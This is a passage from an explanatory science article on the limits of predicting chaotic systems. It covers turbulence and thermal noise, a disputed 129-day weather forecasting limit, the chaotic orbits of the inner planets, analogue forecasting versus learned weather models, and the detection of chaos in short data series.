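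The physicist Sean Carroll suggested a bet on the millionth digit of π as a counterexample to Albrecht and Phillips's claim about all probability. Mathematics fixes the digit, yet someone who has not looked it up can sensibly give each possibility a 10% chance. Albrecht and Phillips answer that the only random element is the choice of which digit to bet on, which comes from a human brain or a roulette wheel. That may explain why such bets are fair in the long run, but a person who faces one given digit is still simply ignorant of it. Their claim about all probability is much more doubtful than the estimate for air, but only the estimate matters for forecasting.

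### Molecular noise in turbulent air

The random motion of molecules matters to a weather forecaster only if it can disturb eddies large enough to affect a forecast. In 1979, David Ruelle analysed how turbulence amplifies this thermal noise, which at first grows exponentially in the smallest eddies.

Near the ground on a breezy day, the smallest eddies are about half a millimetre wide, and the air in them moves at about 3 cm per second. Thermal noise makes the average velocity of a parcel of that size fluctuate by about 5 millionths of a metre per second, or one 6,000th of that speed. An error that grows exponentially becomes 6,000 times larger in about nine Lyapunov times. The eddies turn over in a fiftieth of a second, so even if one Lyapunov time lasted ten turnovers, the noise would make their motion unpredictable within two seconds.

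In *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, Dmytro Bandak, Alexei Mailybaev, Gregory Eyink and Nigel Goldenfeld simulated how thermal noise grows in turbulence. They used typical values for the lowest kilometre or so of the atmosphere, with a temperature of 300 kelvin and eddies up to 1 km wide. The Reynolds number there, which measures how strongly the stirring of a fluid outweighs its viscosity, is about 230 million. Direct simulations of turbulence with thermal noise have reached Reynolds numbers of only about 500, so the team used a shell model.

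The team ran the model repeatedly from each of two starting states, changing only the random molecular noise. One state followed Kolmogorov's theory exactly, and the other was a burst of activity taken from an earlier run. They also tried two forms of noise, because no single form reproduces all the properties of noise in a real fluid. In a control without noise, runs from the same state stayed identical.

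With noise, randomness spread from the smallest eddies to larger ones, as in Lorenz's account. For eddies about 4 mm wide, the spread of outcomes was 10,000 to 100,000 times what thermal noise could directly produce at that size. As the team raised the Reynolds number and the noise became relatively weaker, the spread settled at a fixed width, which is the spontaneous stochasticity found in other shell models. In the runs that started from Kolmogorov's state, eddies of size ℓ above about 10 cm became random after

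t = 3.4 ε^(−1/3) ℓ^(2/3),

where ε, the rate at which energy passes to smaller eddies, was 0.04 watts per kilogram of air.

| Size of eddy | Time until molecular noise makes it random |
|---|---|
| 10 cm | 2 seconds |
| 1 m | 10 seconds |
| 100 m | 3.6 minutes |
| 1 km | 17 minutes |

The formula doesn't include the strength of the noise. Using dimensional analysis, the team estimates that noise would have no such effect only if it were weaker than about e^(−√Re), where Re is the Reynolds number. For air near the ground, this threshold is roughly 10⁻⁶⁵⁰⁰, far below the level of thermal noise.

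The team says its results, which come from a shell model, need confirmation for real fluids. If they hold, no one could forecast the exact pattern of kilometre-wide eddies in these conditions more than 17 minutes ahead, even after measuring every eddy perfectly at the start. In practice, insects, leaves and passing cars disturb the air much more than molecules do, but the simulations imply that removing these disturbances would hardly lengthen the forecast.

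### Does sunlight set a limit of 129 days?

Wei Zhang of the University of Miami, Zoltan Toth, formerly of the US agency NOAA, and four colleagues published a much longer limit in July 2026. They estimate that the weather could be predictable for up to 129 days, give or take seven. (Wei Zhang is not the Fuqing Zhang who led the twin experiments with ECMWF's model.)

Toth explains in Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* that a forecaster who knew the atmosphere's state and laws perfectly could predict the weather forever if the atmosphere were a closed system. But sunlight keeps arriving, and the phases of its photons (where each light wave is in its cycle) are random and unknowable. This quantum noise affects the smallest scales first, then spreads to larger ones. Toth and his colleagues argue that all predictability is gone once sunlight has replaced all the energy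 in the atmosphere.

The limit is thus the atmosphere's total energy divided by the rate at which sunlight replaces it. Round textbook values give almost the same number. The air above each square metre of ground holds about 2.6 billion joules, nearly all of it heat and gravitational potential energy, and the Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre:

2.6 × 10⁹ J / 240 W ≈ 1.1 × 10⁷ s ≈ 125 days.

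The team doesn't expect forecasts to be good for the whole period. According to SciTechDaily, about half of the extra time beyond today's 14 days would be a real extension of current skill, so a forecast 62 days ahead could be as good as a five-day forecast is now. The other half would provide only marginal information. Adrien (2026), in *La limite de prédiction météorologique serait de... 129 jours*, adds that predictions from day 72 onwards would concern only very large motions.

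The weak step is the inference that a system's information is lost once its energy has been replaced. Toth told Physics World that this idea "came to us intuitively", but in general it is false. A pendulum clock replaces the energy of its swing within an hour or so, yet anyone can predict the position of its hands weeks ahead. Conversely, in a chaotic system an error can ruin a forecast when only a tiny share of the energy has been replaced. In the shell model, thermal noise randomises the kilometre-wide eddies within minutes, while the heat in the air stays practically unchanged.

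The turnover time also depends on which energy one counts. The air directly absorbs only about 80 watts of sunlight per square metre, which gives a turnover time of about a year. Including the infrared radiation and other heat that the air receives from the ground shortens it to less than two months. A weather forecast mainly describes the winds, whose energy is only about 1.5 million joules per square metre. Friction removes about 2 watts per square metre, so this energy turns over in about nine days.

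It is also unclear why the countdown to unpredictability should start with sunlight. Albrecht and Phillips estimate that collisions between air molecules produce quantum randomness within a billionth of a second, even in a sealed box at night. Once noise is present at the smallest scales, its spread depends on how fast eddies disturb one another. *Predictability in Rotating Turbulence* (2022) describes the standard result that the horizon depends mainly on the turnover time of the largest eddies of interest. That time does not depend on how long sunlight takes to replace the air's heat. For storm systems, the eddy turnover times add up to roughly six days, or perhaps twice that.

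Lorenz's 1969 theory dealt with errors smaller than today's, and when Selz and Craig simulated such errors, they grew very fast at small scales. A 129-day limit would require them to grow slowly there. Wei Zhang objects to error-growth estimates because, he told SciTechDaily, there is "no observational, theoretical, or modeling experience" with errors this small, but he is right only about observations.

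Making a 62-day forecast as good as today's five-day forecast would mean gaining 57 days. Even if errors never doubled faster than once every two days, the starting error would have to be about 400 million times smaller. Zhang and colleagues gained at most five days from a tenfold reduction in starting error, and Craig and Selz put the limit about a week beyond today's forecasts. Eos reports that a 2025 study of error growth found circulations in the upper atmosphere, around 100 km up, to be predictable for up to 10–20 days. *The Limit of Tropical Cyclone Track Predictabilities* (2026), by Zhou, who co-wrote the 129-day paper, also describes the horizon as controlled by the error in the starting state.

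Some slow, large-scale features of the weather are predictable for months because the ocean changes slowly. The 129-day figure roughly measures how long the atmosphere takes to replace its heat, and there is little reason to treat it as a limit on forecasting. Wei Zhang and his colleagues are working on independent estimates to test it.

### The limits that matter today

The quantum limit applies immediately to the molecules of a gas, and no technology will ever predict which molecules will collide. In billiards and pinball, ordinary imperfections limit prediction more than quantum effects do. A player who places the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it after about three bounces in Heninger's machine, so better engineering could make the forecast several times longer before it reached the quantum limit.

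Weather forecasts are even further from the physical limits. A typical temperature error in today's weather analyses is about a third of a degree, while thermal noise changes the average temperature of a cubic metre of air by about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ degrees, some ten billion times less. In a simple chaotic system where errors double every two days, reducing the error to the level of thermal noise would extend the forecast by more than two months. In the real atmosphere the gain would be far smaller, because errors in small eddies double within seconds or minutes.

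Forecasters have more to gain from measuring the largest scales more accurately. In the model Durran and Gingrich used, a tiny error in the large-scale wind degraded the forecast about as much as knowing nothing about the smallest eddies, and the molecules inside those eddies matter even less.

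## Why can the planets be predicted for millions of years?

The planets' motion is chaotic too, but errors in predicting it take about three million years to double, compared with about two days for the weather. The same formula gives the horizon for both. Astronomers can calculate the shape of the Earth's orbit for at least 50 million years into the past or future, but nobody can predict where on its orbit the Earth will be in 100 million years.

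### An error of 15 metres

Until the late 1980s, most astronomers assumed that the Solar System was stable. The only realistic simulation of all the planets covered just 4,400 years, because Mercury moves so fast that a conventional calculation has to advance in steps of half a day. The French astronomer Jacques Laskar averaged out the planets' motion around the Sun, so his equations described only how the orbits slowly change shape and orientation. The equations had 153,824 terms but allowed steps of 500 years, so a computer could cover 200 million years in a few hours.

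The four inner planets, from Mercury to Mars, are chaotic, with a Lyapunov time of about five million years. The giant planets move very regularly. Laskar published this result in 1989 and recounts it in *Is the Solar System stable?* (Laskar, 2012). In 1992, Gerald Sussman and Jack Wisdom confirmed the five-million-year figure with a direct simulation of 100 million years.

In Laskar's example, someone gets the Earth's present position wrong by 15 metres. The error grows about tenfold every ten million years, so after T million years it is

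d = 15 m × 10^(T/10).

The error grows to 150 metres after 10 million years and 1,500 km after 50 million. Even after 80 million years, it is only 1% of the Earth's distance from the Sun. After 100 million years, it equals that distance, 150 million km, and the forecast is useless.

These figures are rounded. Tenfold growth in ten million years corresponds to a Lyapunov time of 4.3 million years. If the Lyapunov time were exactly five million years, the error would take 115 million years to reach the same size. The Lyapunov time also varies between simulations. *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System* (Mogavero, Hoang and Laskar, 2023) gives a most likely value of around four million years, with very few results below two million or above ten million.

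### From pendulums to planets

Lyapunov times differ enormously between systems. Hyperion, an irregularly shaped moon of Saturn, tumbles chaotically as it orbits. *Nonlinear time series analysis of Hyperion's rotation* (Tarnopolski, 2013) had only 38 brightness measurements, too few for a reliable Lyapunov exponent, so its estimate comes from simulations. The Lyapunov time below for a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, is only an order-of-magnitude estimate based on how fast a 20 cm pendulum balanced upside down starts to fall, which depends on √(length/gravity).

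| System | Lyapunov time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, 20 cm arms | Roughly 0.1 seconds | Estimate from length and gravity |
| Weather | 2–3 days | Doubling times from Simmons and Hollingsworth (a day and a half) and Lorenz (two days) |
| Hyperion's rotation | About 30 days | Tarnopolski |
| Inner planets | About 5 million years | Laskar |

The prediction horizon depends on the size of the initial error and the tolerance as well as on the Lyapunov time. An astronomer who knew Hyperion's orientation to within one degree would lose track of it after about four months, or four Lyapunov times. A single weather forecast stays useful for three or four Lyapunov times. Laskar's 15-metre error takes 23 Lyapunov times to ruin a forecast of the Earth's position, because 15 metres is only a ten-billionth of the Earth's distance from the Sun, a far smaller relative error than any weather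 analysis achieves.

### Orbits that turn almost in step

A planet's orbit is an ellipse, and the gravity of the other planets slowly turns it in two ways. The ellipse rotates within its own plane, and the plane, which is slightly tilted, swivels like a coin wobbling on a table. For the inner planets, one full turn of either kind takes roughly 70,000 to 230,000 years.

The elliptical orbits of Earth and Mars rotate at nearly the same rate, so the faster one gains a full turn on the slower about once every 2.4 million years. The planes of the two orbits also swivel at nearly the same rate, with the faster gaining a full turn in about 1.2 million years, almost exactly half as long. Because these two cycles stay in step, which is called a resonance, the planets' weak pulls on each other add up instead of cancelling out, like well-timed pushes on a swing.

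The orbits of the Earth and Mars are chaotic because this resonance overlaps with another close by, in which the two cycles take equally long. With one resonance alone, the orbits would not be chaotic, and the timing between the cycles would behave rather like a pendulum, which can either swing back and forth or go over the top and keep turning. The top is a tipping point, where a tiny difference decides which happens. Because the resonances overlap, each repeatedly disturbs the motion near the other's tipping point, and the orbits switch between the two resonances at irregular times.

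Laskar proposed this explanation in the early 1990s, but Sussman and Wisdom questioned it, and some later reviews still described the cause as disputed. Mogavero and Laskar therefore used a computer to search the equations for every important resonance, instead of choosing likely ones by hand (*The origin of chaos in the Solar System through computer algebra*, 2022). The strongest included the Earth–Mars resonances and a group involving Mercury, Venus and Jupiter. The two-to-one Earth–Mars resonance was active for 70% of a five-billion-year simulation.

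The strongest resonances were about wide enough to account for the observed Lyapunov time. The match is statistical, because no exact formula connects resonance width to Lyapunov time in a system this complex. Mogavero and Laskar also found many weaker resonances that link all the inner planets, and they think the chaos is best understood as the combined effect of many resonances.

### 2,501 possible futures

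In August 2008, Laskar and his colleague Mickaël Gastineau started 2,501 simulations of the solar system's next five billion years, roughly the time left before the Sun becomes a red giant. Each ran on its own processor core of a new French supercomputer and began from a slightly different state that fitted everything astronomers knew about the solar system's present state. The calculations took about six months.

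In about 99% of the runs, the orbits kept changing as mildly as they have in the recent past. In the other 1%, or about 25 runs, Mercury's orbit became much more elongated, in many cases enough for Mercury to hit Venus or the Sun. According to Science News' *Solar system's future could be bumpy*, Mercury collided with Venus after 1.76 billion years in one run and fell into the Sun in three others.

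In one of the unstable runs, the instability spread to all the inner planets, and Mars passed within 800 km of the Earth after about 3.34 billion years. Laskar and Gastineau then ran 201 variations of this case. Mars hit the Earth in 29 of them, Venus hit the Earth in 18 and Mercury hit it in one. In five others, Mars left the Solar System.

None of these runs can predict where any inner planet will be on a given date a billion years from now, but together they give a probability of about 1% that Mercury's orbit will become unstable before the Sun dies. This forecast extends fifty times further than any forecast of the Earth's position. With only about 25 unstable cases, sampling error alone leaves a range of about 0.6% to 1.4%. An earlier set of 1,000 runs with Laskar's averaged equations also gave about 1%.

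The result depends much more on the physics in the model than on the exact starting state. When Laskar left out general relativity, the probability of a collision within five billion years rose to 60%, although he had expected the Solar System to be more stable. Relativity makes Mercury's ellipse rotate about 8% faster, once every 232,000 years instead of every 252,000. This keeps its rotation further from Jupiter's, which takes 305,000 years, and helps to prevent a resonance that would stretch Mercury's orbit. Forecasts of probabilities can reach billions of years further than forecasts of positions, but only if the model includes every effect that matters.

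Jupiter's influence is essential to the instability of the inner planets. *The Long-Term Dynamical Evolution of Planetary Systems* (2013) notes that they would in principle be stable forever if they were alone with the Sun.

The solar system has a Lyapunov time of five million years, yet recent estimates put the half-life of Mercury's orbit at 30–40 billion years, several thousand times longer. This is partly because small errors mostly change which way the orbits point and have little effect on how elongated they are. Mogavero and colleagues consider this too general to explain such a large gap, so they calculated how fast errors grow in every direction. The slowest-growing errors had a timescale of about 500 million years, a hundred times longer than the fastest. The team traced these slow directions to combinations of the orbits' shapes and tilts that the strongest resonances leave unchanged.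 Only weak resonances can alter them, which limits how quickly Mercury's orbit can become unstable.

Unlike the weather, the planets also have no climatology, or set of fixed long-run statistics. The range of possible orbits keeps widening for billions of years, so even the probabilities of different orbits depend on how far ahead one looks.

### Two asteroids that spoil the forecast

Geologists date rocks by matching patterns in layers of sediment to calculations of the Earth's past orbit. The orbit's eccentricity, a measure of how far an ellipse is from a circle, rises and falls in regular cycles that affect the climate and leave these patterns. The laws of motion work equally well in reverse, so astronomers calculate past orbits from today's, but errors grow in that direction too.

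In *Strong chaos induced by close encounters with Ceres and Vesta*, Laskar, Gastineau and colleagues (2011) found that asteroids limit how far better measurements can extend the reconstruction. If the planets' own chaos were the only difficulty, every tenfold improvement in measurement would add another ten million years. The team ran two pairs of simulations, one with the gravity of five large asteroids and one without it. Within each pair, the starting positions differed by about 1.5 metres for the planets and 15 metres for the asteroids, much less than the real uncertainty. The Earth's eccentricity was predictable for about 60 million years with the asteroids' gravity and nearly 70 million without it.

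Large asteroids such as Ceres and Vesta sometimes pass close to one another, and these encounters make their motion strongly chaotic. Ceres has a Lyapunov time of 28,900 years and Vesta one of about 14,300. Even if astronomers knew their positions to within 15 metres, they would lose track of Ceres after about 400,000 years and of Vesta after about 200,000. After that, nobody could predict when the next encounters would happen. Ceres has about a 6,000th of the Earth's mass and Vesta about a 22,000th, but a close encounter can still change the total energy of the planets' orbits by a few parts in ten trillion. The planets' own chaotic motion then magnifies the effect over tens of millions of years.

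Paris Observatory's *Strong chaos induced by Ceres and Vesta* (2011) considers a space probe that reduces the error in the asteroids' positions from 15 metres to 1.5 millimetres. Astronomers would still be unable to predict either asteroid's position beyond 500,000 years, and the 60-million-year limit on predicting the Earth's orbit would not change. The published Lyapunov times imply a longer horizon for Ceres, about 650,000 years, but the difference is small compared with 60 million years.

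Predicting these disturbances for another ten million years would mean tracking Vesta for another 700 Lyapunov times, which requires about 300 more decimal places in its starting position. Large weather systems pose a similar problem, because errors grow much faster in the small eddies that affect them. Laskar and colleagues call the 60-million-year limit absolute, which seems fair for calculations based only on present-day measurements.

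### Do passing stars matter?

Every million years, about 20 stars pass within one parsec (3.3 light years) of the Sun. Most are too far away to affect the planets noticeably at the time, but chaos also magnifies their weak pulls. Kaib and Raymond (2024), in *Passing Stars as an Important Driver of Paleoclimate*, tested this by running sets of 100 simulations backwards for 150 million years from starting positions that differed by at most a few centimetres. They defined the horizon as the time when the spread in the Earth's eccentricity reached 10% of its average value.

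| Bodies in the simulation | Horizon (million years) |
|---|---|
| Planets | 77 |
| Planets and five asteroids | 67 |
| Planets and passing stars | 60 |
| Planets, asteroids and passing stars | 62 |

The stars reduced the horizon to about 60 million years whether or not the asteroids were present. Adding asteroids should not lengthen the horizon, so differences of two million years are probably due to chance. If this is right, a forecaster who could track Ceres and Vesta perfectly would gain almost nothing. The stars act mainly through the giant planets, whose orbits help to shape the Earth's. When Kaib and Raymond removed the giant planets, the stars' effect on the Earth fell about a hundredfold.

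They also looked at HD 7977, a star slightly heavier than the Sun that passed by about 2.8 million years ago. It probably came no closer than about 13,200 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and a pass at that distance made no visible difference in the simulations. But there is a 5% chance that it came within 3,900 times that distance, which would shorten the horizon to 58 million years and allow new possibilities for the Earth's orbit more than 50 million years ago. Backward calculations start from the orbits that astronomers see today, which such a close pass would have changed, so a calculation that leaves out the star would give the wrong orbits for times before the pass.

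This matters to geologists because they want to know whether the Earth's orbit helped to trigger the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum, a sudden warming 56 million years ago. Kaib and Raymond's model left out the Moon and the slight flattening of the Sun. *No influence of passing stars on paleoclimate reconstructions* (Zeebe and Hernandez, 2025) included both in 384 simulations with random passing stars. For at least 56 million years, 383 of them agreed with a standard reconstruction that has no passing stars. In the exception, an imaginary star came within 700 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and the catalogue of nearby stars shows no sign of such a close pass. Even with HD 7977 at the closer distance, the reconstruction held for about 70 million years.

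When Zeebe and Hernandez left out the Moon and the Sun's flattening, the results diverged much sooner, whether or not they included stars. The Moon slightly changes how fast the orbits turn. In complete models, Earth and Mars switch between their two resonances around 50 million years ago, but without the Moon the switch tends to come closer to the present, which makes the orbits less stable.

Zeebe and Hernandez have the more complete model, and their conclusion about the past 56 million years is more convincing. They do not rule out that stars shorten a horizon beyond that date by a few million years. Kaib and Raymond ran the same model with and without stars, while Zeebe and Hernandez compared their simulations with a single reconstruction. To measure the stars' effect on the horizon itself, someone would have to run the complete model many times with stars and many times without.

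## Can past records replace a model of the system?

A forecaster who does not know a system's laws can instead search its history for a state that resembles today's and predict that what followed then will happen again. This method, called analogue forecasting, works for systems that a few independent numbers can describe, but for the whole atmosphere it would require a record far longer than the age of the universe. Learned weather models do well with only about forty years of data because they do not depend on the same weather recurring.

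### Looking up the future

Let x(n) be today's state. The forecaster looks for an earlier state x(k) that differs from it by at most ε, and forecasts T days ahead by copying what happened T days after the match:

x(n + T) ≈ x(k + T).

The match has to come from a different spell of weather. Yesterday often resembles today, but its future is mostly still unknown.

Until the First World War, weather forecasters largely relied on their memory of similar weather patterns (Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues, 2012, *The prediction of future from the past*). Lewis Fry Richardson argued for solving the equations of moving air instead, as weather centres later did.

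The difference ε between today's state and its match in the past record acts like an initial-condition error, so the usual horizon formula applies and a good forecast needs a close match.

### Lorenz's search of 1963–67

Lorenz based one of his 1969 estimates on a search for analogues, which let him measure error growth in the atmosphere without a model. He compared the heights of three pressure surfaces at about 1,000 points across the northern hemisphere, using two maps a day for five years. He paired only maps from different years whose calendar dates were within a month of each other, which gave more than 400,000 pairs.

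Lorenz found "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones", according to *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances* (Platzer, Yiou and colleagues, 2021). *An Analytic Study of the Predictability of the Flow* (Dockery, 1972), a thesis that Lorenz supervised, gives the details. Even the best pair of weather maps differed by more than half as much as an average pair. Lorenz estimated that it would take 140 years of maps to find a pair that differed by only half the average.

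The differences between the best pairs grew by nearly 10% a day, which means that small errors double in eight days at most. Since large errors grow more slowly than small ones, Lorenz extrapolated with the growth curve that he later also fitted to ECMWF's forecasts. For an error E that levels off at E_max, it can be written as

growth rate = a(1 − E/E_max).

This gave a doubling time of 2.5 days for very small errors.

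The extrapolation is long, and small changes in its inputs matter. Suppose the best pairs differ by 65% of the maximum, and this difference grows by 10% a day. The formula then gives a doubling time of 2.5 days. At the same growth rate, a difference of 55% gives 3.3 days and one of 75% gives 1.8. In 1982, Lorenz obtained a doubling time of 2.4 days from ECMWF's forecasts, using much smaller differences. This agrees well with his earlier figure, but both estimates assume the same growth curve.

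Dockery tried the same method on a laboratory model of the atmosphere, a rotating pan of water heated at the rim and cooled in the middle. Unlike a computer model, the pan contains real small-scale motion. He compared about 100 photographs of the flow and again found no good matches. The pan is symmetrical, so he could also rotate the photographs to create more pairs, but this produced no more good matches. The difference between the closest pairs took 6.6 "days", or rotations of the pan, to double. Extrapolating to small errors, as Lorenz had done, gave a doubling time of 1.7 days, which was not statistically different from Lorenz's 2.5 days.

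### How long is the wait for a match?

Suppose a system spends a fraction p of its time within ε of today's state. In a long record of N independent states, about pN match today's state this closely, so the average gap between matches is N/(pN), or 1/p. Mathematicians call this Kac's lemma.

The fraction p depends on the attractor's dimension D, roughly the number of independent numbers needed to say where on the attractor the system is. It need not be a whole number, and for Lorenz's three equations it is about 2.06. On a line, halving ε halves the share of states that lie within ε. On a surface it leaves a quarter, and in D dimensions it leaves 1/2ᴰ. If L is the range over which the state varies, the average wait for a match is therefore roughly

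(L/ε)ᴰ.

The table assumes, as in the earlier example of a seasonal forecast, that the system produces an independent state every five days.

| Match to within | Wait if D = 3 | Wait if D = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the range | 40 days | 14,000 years |
| A tenth | 14 years | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ years |
| A hundredth | 14,000 years | 1.4 × 10³⁸ years |

For D = 20, even a match to within a tenth takes about 100 million times the age of the universe.

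A longer record also adds little to the forecast. For a record of length N and an attractor of dimension D, the distance to the best match shrinks only as N^(−1/D), so a record ten times as long extends the horizon by (ln 10)/D Lyapunov times. If errors double every two days, the gain is about 2.2 days for D = 3 and eight hours for D = 20.

The formula leaves out a constant factor, which can be large. Cecconi and colleagues searched for matches in two versions of a simple model, the single-scale Lorenz 96 system. When D was about 3.1, roughly 100 recorded states were enough for a match within 1% of the attractor's size, although the formula without the constant gives more than a million. When D was about 6.6, ten million states were not enough. The version with the lower D had 21 variables and the other had 20. This reversal is peculiar to the settings they chose, but it shows that the number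 of variables is a poor guide to the dimension.

The waiting time does not depend on chaos. Twenty frictionless pendulums with unrelated periods are not chaotic, and anyone who knows the periods can predict them far ahead. But someone who relies on all twenty returning to nearly the same positions still has to wait a time of order (L/ε)²⁰. Cecconi and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to forecasting is chaos when the laws are known and dimension when only past records are available.

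Kac's lemma gives the average wait for a state to recur, but individual waits vary widely. Unusual states also take longer to recur than common ones, since the system spends less time near them. Past records are therefore least helpful for rare weather, which is often what people most want to know about.

### Van den Dool's 10³⁰ years

In 1994 the meteorologist Huug van den Dool calculated how long a record one would need to find two atmospheric states that match to within observational error over an area as large as the northern hemisphere. He required a 95% chance of at least one match. Let α be the chance that two random states agree closely enough in one independent direction. The chance that they agree in all D directions is αᴰ, so the chance that none of N past states matches is about e^(−Nαᴰ). Setting this to 5% gives

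N ≈ 3/αᴰ.

His answer was about 10³⁰ years, and *Analog ensemble data assimilation and a method for constructing analogs* (2020) gives the same figure for an effective global forecast. Even 31 directions require about 4 × 10²⁹ years if α is one in ten and there are 73 independent states a year.

With only three directions, the same formula requires 3,000 states, or about 40 years. Analogues can therefore work for a small region, where far less has to match. In earlier work on forecasts for a single spot, van den Dool usually found several good matches, and copying what followed them beat persistence, the assumption that the weather will stay as it is. When the matches led to very different weather, the forecast was less reliable, so the matches served as a kind of ensemble.

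A local match does not last long, because weather keeps arriving from outside the region. A storm moving at 50 km an hour crosses 1,000 km in 20 hours. Small-scale motions missing from the record also make even states with the same large-scale pattern diverge. *The Effects of Unresolved Scales on Analogue Forecasting Ensembles*, by Platzer and Chapron, examines this effect.

Forecasters now usually reduce the number of dimensions first and then use a few dozen matches. By Platzer and colleagues' formula, the 30th-best match is on average about six times as far away as the best one if D = 2, but only about 20% farther if D = 20. In many dimensions, using more matches makes the forecast only slightly worse, because the best match is nearly as bad as the others.

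### Blending past states

Van den Dool also proposed constructing an analogue from several past states. If today's ocean temperatures lie halfway between those of two past years, the forecast is halfway between what followed in each. More generally, the forecaster finds weights that make a combination of past patterns match the present, then applies the same weights to the patterns that followed.

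NOAA Climate Prediction Center's *CPC Constructed Analogue (CA) Statistical Model* describes a constructed analogue for seasonal forecasts. It uses five large-scale patterns of sea-surface temperature in each of the four preceding three-month periods, giving 20 numbers to match. A 39-year record provides 39 adjustable weights, one for each year, which is normally enough to match all 20 numbers exactly. Finding a single year that matches them could require a record longer than the age of the universe.

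A blend of past states evolves into the same blend of their futures only if the system is nearly linear, meaning that the effects of separate changes add up. That may be a fair approximation for slow changes in the ocean, but it fails for storms more than a few days ahead. The 2020 paper on data assimilation avoids much of this difficulty by using analogues only to estimate which errors in a physics-based forecast tend to occur together. A record of practical length can be good enough for that.

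### When a rough match is enough

A forecaster who cares only about the slow, large-scale part of a system does not need a past state to match the present one in its small details. Cecconi and colleagues tested this with a model that had five slow variables, each coupled to ten small, fast ones. The dimension was about 10 for very close matches, but only about 3 for rough matches that ignored differences as small as the fast variables. The slow variables also lost predictability much more slowly than the fast ones.

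Tides are a practical example of forecasting partly from past records. Laplace had worked out the equations for tides, but they are hard to solve for a real coastline. Lord Kelvin and George Darwin instead described the water level at a port as the sum of some 10 or 20 regular waves. They took the waves' frequencies from a theory of how the Moon and Sun move, and their sizes and timing from past measurements at the port, so the method does not rely on records alone. Kelvin and Darwin built a machine of gears and pulleys to add up the waves, and such machines were used until digital computers replaced them. Later studies of tide records found effective dimensions between three and four, even though the water also contains many small eddies.

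### Why forty years can be enough

Cecconi and colleagues wrote in 2012 that forecasts from data alone soon become problematic in systems with even moderately many dimensions, such as the weather. Their argument still holds for any method that needs past states to recur. Learned weather models don't need this because they fit a rule for one short time step and apply it repeatedly.

A forecaster who knows the form of the rule can need far fewer records, as the logistic map, which turns x into 4x(1 − x), shows. Predicting one step to within 0.001 by looking up the nearest past value takes about 2,000 evenly spaced records. A forecaster who knows the rule is quadratic needs only three exact records, because three points determine a parabola. For a quadratic rule with 20 variables, 231 suitable states determine every coefficient, whereas a lookup to within a tenth of the range needs about 10²⁰.

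A neural network does not start with the right formula, so it needs far more data than this. But it fits one smooth function to all its data, so it can use what it learns from one state to forecast a rather different one. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think this is an important reason why the old estimate does not apply to learned models.

They also point out that these models can learn from similar weather in other places. Over six hours, the weather at one place depends mostly on conditions nearby, and air obeys the same laws everywhere. Forty years of six-hourly data contain about 58,000 global maps. Dividing each map into patches of a million square kilometres gives some 30 million examples. Many of them are nearly alike, but the model no longer needs a past match for the whole hemisphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite research on Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024 that suggests learned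 models could draw on similar events in other regions.

Their third reason is coarse-graining, which made the large scales easier to forecast in their Lorenz 96 experiments.

It is well established that forty years of data are enough for good medium-range forecasts and that lookup performs much worse in high dimensions. How much each of the three reasons contributes is still conjecture. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suspect that van den Dool's assumptions about the atmosphere's dimension account for part of the gap, and they consider it an open problem to explain how accuracy depends on the amount of training data. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to van den Dool, because he required a match within observational error, and forecasts with much larger errors can still be useful.

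Learned weather models have not really replaced physics with records either. They train mostly on ERA5, a reanalysis that used a physics-based model to fill the gaps between observations, so their training data already contain much of the physics in that model's equations. Learned models also still have trouble where the record is thin. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite studies in which learned models failed to forecast tropical cyclones stronger than any in their training data, and in which physics-based models did better on record-breaking extremes.

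### Learned forecasts of simpler chaos

Researchers have also trained networks on chaotic systems much simpler than the weather. In 2018 Jaideep Pathak, Edward Ott and colleagues at the University of Maryland popularised reservoir computing for this purpose. A reservoir computer feeds data into a large network whose random connections never change. Training adjusts only the last step, which turns the network's activity into a forecast, so linear regression is enough. The computer then uses each forecast as its next input. The Maryland group forecast the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a model of a flickering flame front, for about eight Lyapunov times. For large systems they used many small reservoirs, each covering one stretch of the front and its surroundings, so training data did not have to grow exponentially with the size of the system.

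William Gilpin compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 low-dimensional chaotic systems in 2023. The best were large general-purpose networks, and some of their forecasts stayed accurate for up to two dozen Lyapunov times. Methods with some physics built in still did better when data were scarce. An error growing at the average rate becomes about 26 billion times larger over 24 Lyapunov times, so forecasts this long depend on nearly noise-free simulated data. If an instrument measures the state only to within 1% of its range, the error grows as large as the range after about 4.6 Lyapunov times, even if the learned rule is perfect.

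More recent models can forecast a chaotic system that was not in their training data from a short sample of its behaviour, without further training. Yuanzhao Zhang and Gilpin reported in 2025 that these pretrained models could compete with networks trained specially for each system, particularly when there was little data. But they also found that the models often copied what had followed an earlier stretch of the sample that resembled the latest values. This is analogue forecasting, and a simple program that did only this beat the pretrained models in Zhang and Gilpin's tests. The program's accuracy improved with the length of the sample at a rate that depended on the attractor's dimension, as expected from the recurrence argument.

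The same year, Gilpin and two colleagues presented Panda, a model trained on about 20,000 simulated chaotic systems instead of a general collection of time series. It could forecast new chaotic systems without retraining, including some described by a kind of equation absent from its training data. This is some evidence that a pretrained model can learn to do more than copy.

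## How can one tell whether a population, an epidemic or an economy is chaotic?

Gilpin and his colleagues knew that their test systems were chaotic because they had chosen the equations. An ecologist with 50 yearly counts of owls has no equations and no record of most things that affect them. Random events such as hard winters also disturb the population, and the counts contain errors. Such a short, noisy series can look the same whether the system is chaotic or random. Researchers have still found strong evidence of chaos in laboratory populations, fairly good evidence in plankton and in some historical measles epidemics, and no convincing evidence in economies.

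### Rebuilding a state from one variable

The logistic map, which turns x into 4x(1 − x), produces a chaotic series that standard linear statistics cannot distinguish from pure noise, because successive values are uncorrelated (Kugiumtzis, Lillekjendlie and Christophersen, 1994, *Chaotic time series*). Early computers even used the map to generate random numbers. Yet a graph of each value against the one before it shows a perfect parabola.

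Most real systems have more than one variable, so such a graph shows only a cloud of points. Delay embedding is a way around this. The analyst replaces each measurement with a list of m measurements, spaced a time τ apart:

(x(t), x(t − τ), x(t − 2τ), …, x(t − (m − 1)τ)).

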